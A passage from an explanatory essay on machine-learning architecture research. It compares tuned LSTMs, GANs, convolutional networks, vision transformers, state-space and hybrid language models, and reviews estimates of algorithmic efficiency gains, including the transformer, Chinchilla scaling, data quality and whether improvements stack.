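Tuning lowered the LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank by more than ten points and moved it from last place to first. The tuned designs were only about four points apart. The researchers estimated that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust on these datasets, so the designs did not perform equally, but the newer ones had looked better in published results because the LSTM baselines were weak. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion.

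Such tuning was expensive. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one LSTM, and the settings did not carry over well. A small LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 on WikiText-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank, and 69.1 with settings tuned for WikiText-2. (The transformer, which trains more efficiently, later replaced all three designs.)

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) gave a similar but weaker result. A GAN consists of a generator that makes images and a discriminator trained to tell them from real ones. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions, trying 100 hyperparameter settings per version on each dataset and retraining with the best setting 50 times. It concluded that most versions could reach similar scores with enough tuning.

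*Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN) and found sizable differences on CelebA, a set of pictures of faces. The average distance between generated and real images (lower is better) ranged from 30.0 to 65.6, with standard deviations of about 1 to 4. The ranking also varied by dataset, and WGAN GP scored best on CelebA but worst on handwritten digits. However, the experiment is weak evidence about architecture, because the versions differ in their loss functions and nearly all of them used the same networks. A later benchmark, *StudioGAN* (2022), did find differences between architectures. For example, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN.

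### Convolutional networks against vision transformers

The change of architecture was much larger for images. Vision transformers began to displace convolutional networks around 2020, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that they outperform ResNets "by a significant margin" when models and datasets are both large. But ResNets date from 2016 or earlier, so such comparisons are between a new design and an old one.

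*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, a purely convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers on several benchmarks. Many of its design choices had appeared separately over the previous decade, but nobody had examined them together.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested the claim about scale. They trained NFNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2021, on about 4 billion labeled images, changing only simple settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet and compared the results with published ones for vision transformers.

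| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Estimated TPU core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

At similar computation, convolution and attention give almost identical results. The best NFNet without the extra images had reached 86.8%, so more data and computation added about 3.5 points.

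The match is less exact than it appears in the table. The vision transformers were trained on an earlier collection of about 3 billion images, and their accuracies come from other teams' papers. The core-hours are estimates for a chip that suits NFNets particularly well, and three of the four researchers had helped invent NFNets. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that convolutional networks stop improving at large scale, as many researchers had believed.

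### Language models without attention

Language is a harder test because a word's meaning can depend on something thousands of words earlier. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer and state-space models with about 8 billion weights, using the same data and hyperparameters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each model. His 64 training runs covered transformers, Mamba-2 and two linear-attention designs, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights and 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

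The table shows 8-billion-weight models from both studies. The rival is Mamba-2 in the first study and an improved Gated DeltaNet in the second. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and guessing scores 25%.

| Study and training data | Test | Transformer | Rival without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waleffe and colleagues, 1.1 trillion tokens | Five language tasks | 67.9% | 68.6% |
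| | MMLU | 46.3% | 29.2% |
| Waleffe and colleagues, 3.5 trillion tokens | Five language tasks | 68.1% | 70.6% |
| | MMLU | 50.1% | 48.7% |
| Allen-Zhu, 1 trillion tokens | 13 knowledge and common-sense tasks | 66.9% | 68.0% |
| | MMLU | 60.6% | 63.1% |
| | Answering from a supplied passage | 64.7% | 61.3% |

On the general language tasks, the models without attention did slightly better. The one large gap, on MMLU, shrank from 17 points to 1.4 when the models were trained about three times as long. The models in the 2026 study showed no such gap even when trained on 1 trillion tokens. The reason is unclear, because the training data, tuning and architectures all differed from those used in 2024.

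Allen-Zhu's results also suggest why unlike designs may score alike. He added what he calls Canon layers, which give each token a weighted sum of its own numbers and those of the three tokens before it. Without them, Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than simpler linear attention. With them, the two were within 0.3 points of each other at every size, and their training losses nearly coincided. He infers that Gated DeltaNet's more complicated memory update had mainly been helping neighboring tokens exchange information. If so, the two designs had different ways of doing the same job, and an architecture search that counted them as distant from each other would be misled. (Allen-Zhu devised the Canon layers and the improved versions of both designs.)

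### What a fixed-size memory must lose

Of Allen-Zhu's three tests in the table, the transformer wins only the one on supplied passages, and there is a mathematical reason to expect some difference there. Suppose a network reads a random text of L tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of D, and then has to repeat it. There are D^L possible texts. If the memory has b bits, it can be in only 2^b different states, and texts that leave it in the same state lead to the same output. At most 2^b texts can therefore come out right:

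share of texts copied correctly ≤ 2^b / D^L

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved this bound for every model with a fixed-size memory, regardless of how it updates that memory or how many weights it has. For example, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each hold 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the memory has room for about 2,050 random tokens. Each token beyond that divides the share of texts the model can copy by 50,000. A transformer avoids the limit because its store of keys and values grows with the text.

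The bound alone does not explain why real models fail. Allen-Zhu's biggest linear-attention models make mistakes after a few hundred tokens, even though their memory holds 32 × 256 × 4,096, or about 34 million, numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers could in principle store tens of millions of tokens.

Part of the difficulty comes from storing everything in one matrix. Suppose all keys have length 1 and nothing fades. Reading the memory with the key of token j then returns

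S k_j = v_j + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j), summed over all other tokens i

The first term is the right answer and the rest is interference. The interference is certain to vanish only if all the keys are at right angles to each other, and a 128-dimensional space fits only 128 such keys. The network therefore has to learn which tokens to store before it receives the query.

Jelassi and colleagues gave Mamba a lookup task in two orders. Mamba failed on texts longer than those it had trained on when the text came before the search phrase, but handled longer texts perfectly when the phrase came first, since it could scan for the phrase and ignore everything else. They also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba models generally had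 slightly lower perplexity.

Allen-Zhu used an even simpler test. The model reads five sentences, each giving a person's year of birth, with unrelated Wikipedia text between them, and has to recall one of the years. Guessing among the five years scores 20%.

| Unrelated tokens | Transformers with 8 billion weights | Linear and state-space models with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 99% | At least 99% |
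| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% for the better one | At most 50.2% |

Five names and years are far too little to fill the memory, so Allen-Zhu concludes that these models are slow to learn recall and that longer training or better data might fix this. Poor recall on ordinary texts therefore seems to be mainly a learning problem, though it is unavoidable when a text is long enough.

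### Hybrids

Adding a few attention layers removes most of this weakness. Waleffe and colleagues also trained a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After 3.5 trillion tokens, it beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. A version adapted to long texts looked up numbers perfectly in a phone book of more than 150,000 tokens.

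The largest controlled comparison so far also favors a hybrid. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) took Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. They trained the hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens. It reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU accuracy with 49% fewer. Both models used about the same compute per token, so these are compute-equivalent gains of roughly 1.5 and 2.

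The layers that Gated DeltaNet replaced each had access to only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the experiment shows that Gated DeltaNet works better alongside full attention than short-range attention does. It does not show that Gated DeltaNet is better than full attention. The hybrid did not beat the transformer on every test. After the main training phase, it was 2.5 points behind on code. On RULER, a test of long texts, it scored 92.8% against the transformer's 95.8% at 4,000 tokens, but 76.9% against 70.9% at 64,000. Both models were adapted to long texts by the same method.

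*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) examined the same two models word by word. The hybrid predicted text better on average, but the transformer was sometimes better when the next word repeated earlier text. In hybrids, attention and linear attention may also depend on each other. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) reports that attention performs retrieval, while linear attention helps determine what attention searches for.

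Hybrids are easy to reach by small changes because attention layers and Gated DeltaNet layers both take in a list of positions and output another of the same shape. Merrill and colleagues had to adjust little besides the number and size of the layers' internal parts. Replacing a few layers can therefore produce an architecture that works very differently.

### Architectures that fell behind

Some alternatives to the transformer perform worse than it does. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes on the same web text for the same number of steps. They then trained the models further on language tasks. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Model sizes are approximate.

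| Architecture | 60–80 million weights | 220 million | 0.7–1 billion | 2–3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 59.9 | 63.6 | 65.6 | 64.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 55.1 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 58.9 |
| Performer (an early form of linear attention) | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

Tay and colleagues found that the ordinary transformer improved fastest as computation increased, although it was not the best at every size. The Evolved Transformer outperformed it at the smallest size shown but did worse at every larger one. The convolutional network and MLP-Mixer improved little as they grew larger.

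Models with the same loss can still differ in ability. The largest MLP-Mixer had the same loss on web text, 1.61, as a transformer a quarter of its size, but its SuperGLUE score was 19 points lower. Many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Attention can do this directly, whereas fixed mixing weights cannot adapt to what the texts contain. Recognizing the object in a picture probably depends less on such comparisons, which may be why convolutional networks compare better with transformers on that task.

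These results do not settle which families can scale. All ten architectures used essentially the same training recipe, which came from work on transformers, and some of the scores look erratic. For example, a transformer with gated activations scored 74.5, 74.3 and 82.9 at the three larger sizes. Performer's linear attention failed in 2022, but later versions of linear attention with fading memories and short convolutions matched the transformer on standard benchmarks at 8 billion weights.

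### What equal scores imply

These results may mean that good architectures are common. Smith and colleagues say that computation and data matter most to the performance of any "sensibly designed" network, meaning one that is expressive enough and passes gradients through its layers stably. If they are right, a good architecture is easy to find because any network that meets those two conditions will do.

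Yet the architectures that perform alike also have much in common. In Allen-Zhu's largest linear-attention models, the recurrent layer holds only 6/13 of the weights in each block, and the rest are in a feed-forward layer like a transformer's. For a controlled comparison, he also gave Mamba-2 feed-forward layers, which it normally lacks. Nearly all the competitive designs have shortcuts around their layers, some way of keeping the numbers in range, and weights trained by gradient descent. The evidence suggests that there are many good ways to move information between positions once these other parts are in place. The evidence is much weaker for networks without those parts, and most of the random programs in Primer's search space could not even train stably.

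Data and computation may partly explain why different architectures get similar scores, but architecture still affects how much a network gets out of its data. Among transformers in the 2026 study, going from 1.3 to 8 billion weights raised the average on the 13 tasks from 57.7% to 66.9%, about nine points. At 8 billion weights, the four architectures without Canon layers differed by only 1.1 points. However, a hybrid reached the same MMLU accuracy with half the tokens, and MLP-Mixer did not improve as it grew. Neither result would be expected if data and computation set a limit that any competent architecture could reach.

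Equal scores may also mean that the test is not sensitive enough to show differences. Recall is the clearest case, since all the models without attention tend to forget a birth year, but the average over 13 tasks doesn't show this. One popular recall test also fails to detect the weakness. It hides a single odd sentence in a long text, which models can learn to notice, and every model in the study scored above 99% on it with 500 tokens. A test can also be too hard to separate designs. When the models had to combine two simple facts to find a birth year, only the 8-billion-weight transformers did clearly better than guessing.

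Small experiments are especially likely to miss real differences between architectures. Allen-Zhu's earlier work, using models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, found almost no differences between carefully tuned architectures, though some became clear at 1 trillion tokens. Many academic comparisons are about this size. *LT2* (2026), for example, reports that several more efficient replacements for full attention score within about one point of it in models that reuse their layers, at 0.6 and 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. This may well hold at larger scale too, but a tie at this size is weak evidence that it does.

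The choice of architectures also biases these comparisons. Researchers usually run large, well-tuned tests only on families that have done well in small ones, so comparisons at 8 billion weights include almost no bad designs. The close scores are therefore weak evidence of how common good designs are in the whole space. The bias can also hide good designs, because researchers rarely retry an architecture that fails with a borrowed training recipe. They did retry convolutional networks, but those had dominated image recognition for almost a decade and their inventors had access to Google's computers. For language models, a single run with 8 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens costs roughly $100,000, and Allen-Zhu trained every design of that size twice, at different learning rates.

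## Which changes made training so much more efficient?

Many different architectures reach similar scores when given enough data and computation. Even so, training a language model of a given quality takes far less computation than it did ten years ago. Researchers who have tried to explain this saving attribute most of it to very few changes, the largest of which saves more as developers use more computation.

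### The case for computation

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation win in the end by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The available computation hardly changes during a single research project, so building in human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. But much more computation soon becomes available, and simpler methods then overtake the hand-built ones. One of his examples is computer chess, where the methods that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game.

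Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found something similar within one family of designs, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A transformer's loss fell predictably as they added weights, data and computation. Its shape, such as how many layers it had and how wide they were, made little difference over a wide range if the number of weights stayed the same. Searching for the ideal shape within that range would therefore gain little. The finding doesn't extend to architecture in general, because nearly all the networks they tested were transformers.

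### Estimating a 22,000-fold gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly the computation needed for a given loss has fallen. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on Penn Treebank or on collections of Wikipedia articles. Retraining them all at different sizes would have been far too expensive, so they fitted a formula to the published results:

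L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, Y the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. The other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the second is the error due to limited data. Both terms shrink every year even if N and D stay the same, which is how the formula represents better algorithms. According to the fit, the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

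Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, this rate would give a 22,000-fold gain, or a little over 14 halvings. (Later papers often date the figure from 2012, when the dataset begins.) Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that their data don't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also estimate that the computation developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it contributed more than better algorithms did, much as Sutton would have expected.

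The formula assumes that progress is equally useful to small and large models, and that every laboratory has equally good algorithms in any given year. The second assumption is clearly false. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, acknowledges that correcting it might lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

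### Two changes that save more at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the total gain of 22,000 by measuring individual changes. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Normalizing before each layer instead of after it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of plain gradient descent reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The factors for rotary position embeddings and SwiGLU were 1.44 and 1.17. All the tested changes together, including the move from an LSTM to a transformer, gave only 7.9 at this scale. Adding generous published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises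 that to about 76, almost 300 times less than the total.

The missing gain could come from scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain varies with the number of arithmetic operations in training (C). To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. They estimated that no model can get its loss below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted 1.9 from every loss. They then fitted one curve to the LSTMs and another to the transformers.

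LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 / C^0.067

Modern transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows because its exponent is larger. At equal loss, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, so ten times as much computation multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain rose from 7.9 to 29 within the experiments, and extrapolating the curves gives about 77 for the computation typical of 2017. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, so the benefit of the later refinements grows little with scale.

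The other large change concerns how to divide computation between a bigger model and more data. Training a transformer takes roughly C = 6ND operations. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, and the rule now carries the name of their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to small models, an incomplete count of the weights and a warm-up period of fixed length. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of the mistake from the Chinchilla formula:

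L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The comparison uses 1.3 × 10^22 operations as the typical training budget for notable models in 2023. Kaplan's rule would spend this on a model of about 50 billion weights trained on 43 billion tokens, for which the formula predicts a loss of 2.22. The best split of the same budget is about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, which gives a lower loss. A model with the best balance of weights and tokens could reach 2.22 with about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, 3.7 times fewer.

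Since gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

| Change | Gain at 2023 computation | log₁₀ of the gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
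| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

These are shares of the reconstructed gain. Of the full 22,000-fold gain, the transformer would account for 59% and Chinchilla for 13%, and a factor of about 6.5 would remain unexplained.

Efficiency can therefore rise steadily each year without a steady stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share the same design but use more and more computation. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two. Developers who had stopped searching for better designs in 2017 and only bought more chips would still have appeared to make rapid algorithmic progress.

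### Tiny LSTMs and long extrapolations

The largest LSTM in these experiments had 20.5 million weights, and training it took about 10^17 operations. The 2023 level is about 100,000 times higher. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated further still, to around 4 × 10^25 operations, which is 3,360 times the 2023 level. Extrapolating this far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed and changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it, so the finding that they dominate is better supported than the figure of 3,360.

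The LSTM baseline may also have been weak. It had a single layer, although a two-layer version did worse at every size the researchers tried. They tuned the learning rate at each size but took most other settings from Melis and colleagues, who had themselves found that a thoroughly tuned LSTM can outperform models that had seemed clearly better. The LSTM's training also passed the error signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of its text. But 128 tokens is very short, and attention probably helps more with longer texts, so the experiments may understate the transformer's lead in this respect.

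Other estimates of the transformer's gain are much lower. Ho and colleagues put it at a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Their formula gives the transformer almost the same gain at every scale, so any increase in the gain at larger scales would appear as general progress over time. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a range of 10 to 50 at large scale.

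The Chinchilla figure is uncertain too, because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before they switched, and for many models outsiders don't know what rule they followed. The small share left for other changes may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts also grows with scale. The gain is 7-fold at 10^22 operations in one study and 20-fold at only 10^20 in the other. These estimates differ widely, but if either is roughly right, mixture of experts is a third major change and the transformer's share is smaller than estimated.

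### How much is due to better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that such gains explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. He compared two open models. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while the newer Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, material that closely resembles the tests used to evaluate models.

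Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a public model recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 and its web pages to OLMo-2 and the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained small models with different combinations of recipe and dataset and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, newer data had a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer recipes. Changing both gave a gain of about 15, well short of the 44 or so expected from multiplying the two.

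The comparison begins after the transformer's arrival, so it doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues' main result. But it suggests that since 2019 developers have gained more at this scale from choosing better text than from changing the network or the optimizer. Large models may benefit less from better text. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, whereas strict filtering can leave too little text to train a large model. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure for many model improvements, whose main value was to keep very large training runs stable and affordable.

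### Faster estimates from 2025

Estimates based on benchmarks give much higher rates of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so that even models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. It assumes that a model's score depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The paper uses the models' capabilities and training computation to estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year.

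*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a simpler method. For each level of capability, the team found the models that had reached it with the least training computation so far and fitted a line to that computation over time. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. One reader suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result, but without them the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader's other complaint, about the spread of the rates, is harder to answer, since the rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000.

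| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss after pretraining, 2012–2023, along the historical growth in computation | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 (1.5–1.65) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks | 6 (2–50) |
| MIRI, overall guess | Catching up with existing models, including later training | 20 (2–200) |
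| Epoch AI, overall guess | All training | 10 (2–50) |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's measures catching up, or how quickly the computation needed to reach a known level of capability falls. One way to catch up is distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its larger model's capability with about 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation used to train the larger model. Newer models may also do better on benchmarks because their developers trained them on similar questions. A high rate of catching up is therefore weak evidence that researchers find new designs easily.

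### Was the transformer a rare find?

If one architecture produced most of the gain, the difficulty of the whole search depends heavily on how hard that architecture was to find. Its central idea took three years to develop. In 2014 the best neural translators used one recurrent network to convert a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and another to write the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention that year, which let the second network use every word of the original, weighted by relevance. In 2015 researchers at Stanford tried simpler ways of calculating the weights, including the dot product of two lists of numbers, which transformers still use. By 2016 one group had built an LSTM that applied attention to earlier words in the text it was reading, and another, at Google, had compared pairs of sentences using attention without a recurrent network.

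The 2017 transformer kept attention and dropped recurrence for translation too. It calculated several sets of attention weights in parallel and stacked many layers, with shortcut connections borrowed from image networks. Each earlier design had worked well enough to publish, so researchers could follow a series of improving designs. Hernandez and Brown, whom Ho and colleagues cite, found that the transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less computation. Part of that gain came from the designs in between.

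The last step, removing the recurrent network, was still a large one because it required another change at the same time. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the translator would have become worse if the inventors hadn't also added codes for word positions. They had a reason to try, because recurrent networks process words one after another and leave much of a parallel chip idle. A blind search that changes one part at a time might well have stopped before this step, and the later searches by So and colleagues that started from random designs never reached the transformer's level.

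The transformer was thus more like the last in a series of steps than a rare design that was hard to find, though taking that last step required some foresight. Others would probably have found it before long. Its advantage over LSTMs was already about 8-fold in tiny models, and Forethought argues that with today's computation even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Linear-attention networks that do nearly as well as transformers suggest there was more than one way to overcome the LSTM's limits, although their designers could learn from the transformer.

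### Reasoning training

Since OpenAI's o1 appeared in 2024, many of the largest gains have come from training done after pretraining. The model writes out its reasoning step by step, a verifier checks the final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This approach needs no theory of how to solve each kind of problem, so it is the sort of general method Sutton had in mind. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from 10 times more pretraining computation. These models also use much more computation for each answer, which the estimate doesn't count.

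Reasoning training probably depends on scale because a model can learn only from problems that it sometimes solves. Suppose it makes 64 attempts at each problem. By the random-search formula, at least one attempt succeeds in about 96% of cases if each has a 5% chance, but in only about 0.006% if each has a one-in-a-million chance. A model with the lower chance would almost never have a success to learn from. The same training method would then amount to blind search with a weak model but allow a stronger one to improve gradually. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

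Forethought reports that small models learn less from this training and stop improving sooner, but it found no conclusive evidence of how the gain grows with scale. This growth is hard to measure because the gain also depends on the data and on all the earlier stages of training. There is also no agreed way to test how far the new skills extend to unfamiliar problems, where reasoning training may help most.

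## Do separate improvements add up?

Each of the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half of the computation by itself, so such changes matter mainly in combination. If one change cuts the computation needed by a factor of a and an independent one cuts it by a factor of b, full stacking means that

combined gain = a × b

If improvements stack fully, their gains multiply, so gains of 1.5 and 1.2 together give 1.8. The landscape is then like the thirty independent yes-or-no choices, where hill-climbing finds the best design in one pass.

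Two changes give less than a × b if they fix the same fault, because the first leaves little for the second to fix. They may also share a limit, as when two faster kernels help little because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Changes give more than a × b if one makes the other usable. Adam, the predecessor of AdamW, lets transformers train with less compute, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers, so part of Adam's value came only with the new architecture.

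### Adding a change and taking it away

How well gains seem to stack depends on whether researchers add each change to an old design or remove it from a new one. Suppose two changes improve a design by factors of a and b when added alone, and by a × b × s when added together. The factor s is 1 if the gains stack fully, below 1 if the changes overlap and above 1 if they depend on each other. An ablation removes one change from the complete design, so it measures a × s for one change and b × s for the other. Multiplying these results gives a × b × s², which is s times the true combined gain, so it overstates the total when the changes depend on each other and understates it when they overlap.

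Gundlach and colleagues measured their gains by ablation. They then replaced four parts of the modern transformer at once (the activation function, the normalization, the position codes and the learning-rate schedule) to get something close to the 2017 design. The four separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern design was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old one. Including the step from an LSTM to the older transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured one 7.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the gain that survived is

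log 7.9 / log 21.7 = 0.90 / 1.34 ≈ 0.67

or about two thirds. If that share held generally, ten changes that each gave a factor of 1.2 would cut computation by a factor of about 3.4 instead of 6.2. Patel and Han's comparison of newer data and newer training recipes gives a similar share, about 71%.

Small refinements may keep less than two thirds of their predicted gain. The predicted and measured totals both include the same step from the LSTM to the older transformer, worth a factor of about 6, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the other four changes. Their combined gain was measured at a factor of 1.33, only 23% of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. But the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the separate gains used for the prediction come from individual training runs. Individual runs give a combined factor of 2.7, which would be 78% of the predicted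 gain. The four changes fall short of the prediction by either method, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

Gundlach and colleagues compare the result to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because the other parts no longer suit that engine. In the formula, s is then above 1. A change can look valuable in an ablation but bring much less when added alone to the older design. A search that starts from the older design and tries one change at a time might even reject the change.

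### Six improvements to one game-playing agent

Reinforcement learning provides an example of improvements that overlap. DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, learns to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen by estimating how much reward each action will lead to. Other researchers then published many extensions, usually testing each one separately. In *Rainbow* (2017), Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined six of them in a single agent and tested it on 57 games. They scaled each score so that random play gets 0% and a human expert 100%, then compared agents by their median score across the games. DQN's median was 79%.

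| Extension | What it does | Median score before combination | Effect of removing it from Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Q-learning | Chooses an action with one network and rates it with another, which reduces overestimates | 117% | Little difference |
| Prioritized replay | Learns more often from experiences that the agent predicted badly | 140% (with double Q-learning) | Large drop |
| Dueling networks | Estimates the value of a situation separately from the advantage of each action | 151% (with double Q-learning) | No significant difference |
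| Multi-step learning | Counts the rewards of several steps before relying on an estimate | – | Large drop |
| Distributional learning | Predicts how likely different totals of reward are instead of just their average | 164% | No difference for 40 million frames, then a growing gap |
| Noisy networks | Adds adjustable noise so that the agent tries new actions | 118% | Worse overall, better in a few games |
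| All six (Rainbow) | | 223% | |

Rainbow clearly beat every separate extension. It matched DQN's best performance after 7 million frames of play and passed the best of the other agents after 44 million, out of a full run of 200 million. Run times differed by less than 20% between the variants, so needing fewer frames also meant needing much less computation.

The gains still added up only partly. If the five extensions with a score in the table had each multiplied the median by as much as before, they would have raised it about 7-fold. All six together raised it 2.8-fold. The comparison is rough because median game scores need not multiply the way computing requirements do, and some of the scores come from other teams' papers.

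Double Q-learning shows how a useful extension can become redundant. It had raised the median from 79% to 117%, but removing it from Rainbow made little difference. Hessel and colleagues found that the likely reason was that the distributional part of the agent can only predict totals between −10 and +10. Actual totals were often higher, so the agent tended to underestimate them with or without double Q-learning. The cap seems to have already prevented the overestimates that double Q-learning was meant to correct. The researchers thought double Q-learning might matter more with a wider range.

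Hessel and colleagues picked six extensions whose benefits were more likely to add up, because they dealt with distinct problems and each had already improved performance. A random selection from the literature would presumably have overlapped more. The interactions may also depend on the games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Obando-Ceron and Castro revisited Rainbow in 2021 and argued that smaller tests can reveal different interactions between its parts.

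### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition provides a much longer series of combined changes. In *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as fast as possible. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reached about that loss in 45 minutes with a copy of OpenAI's small, 124-million-weight GPT-2 model. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training and test text. They must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

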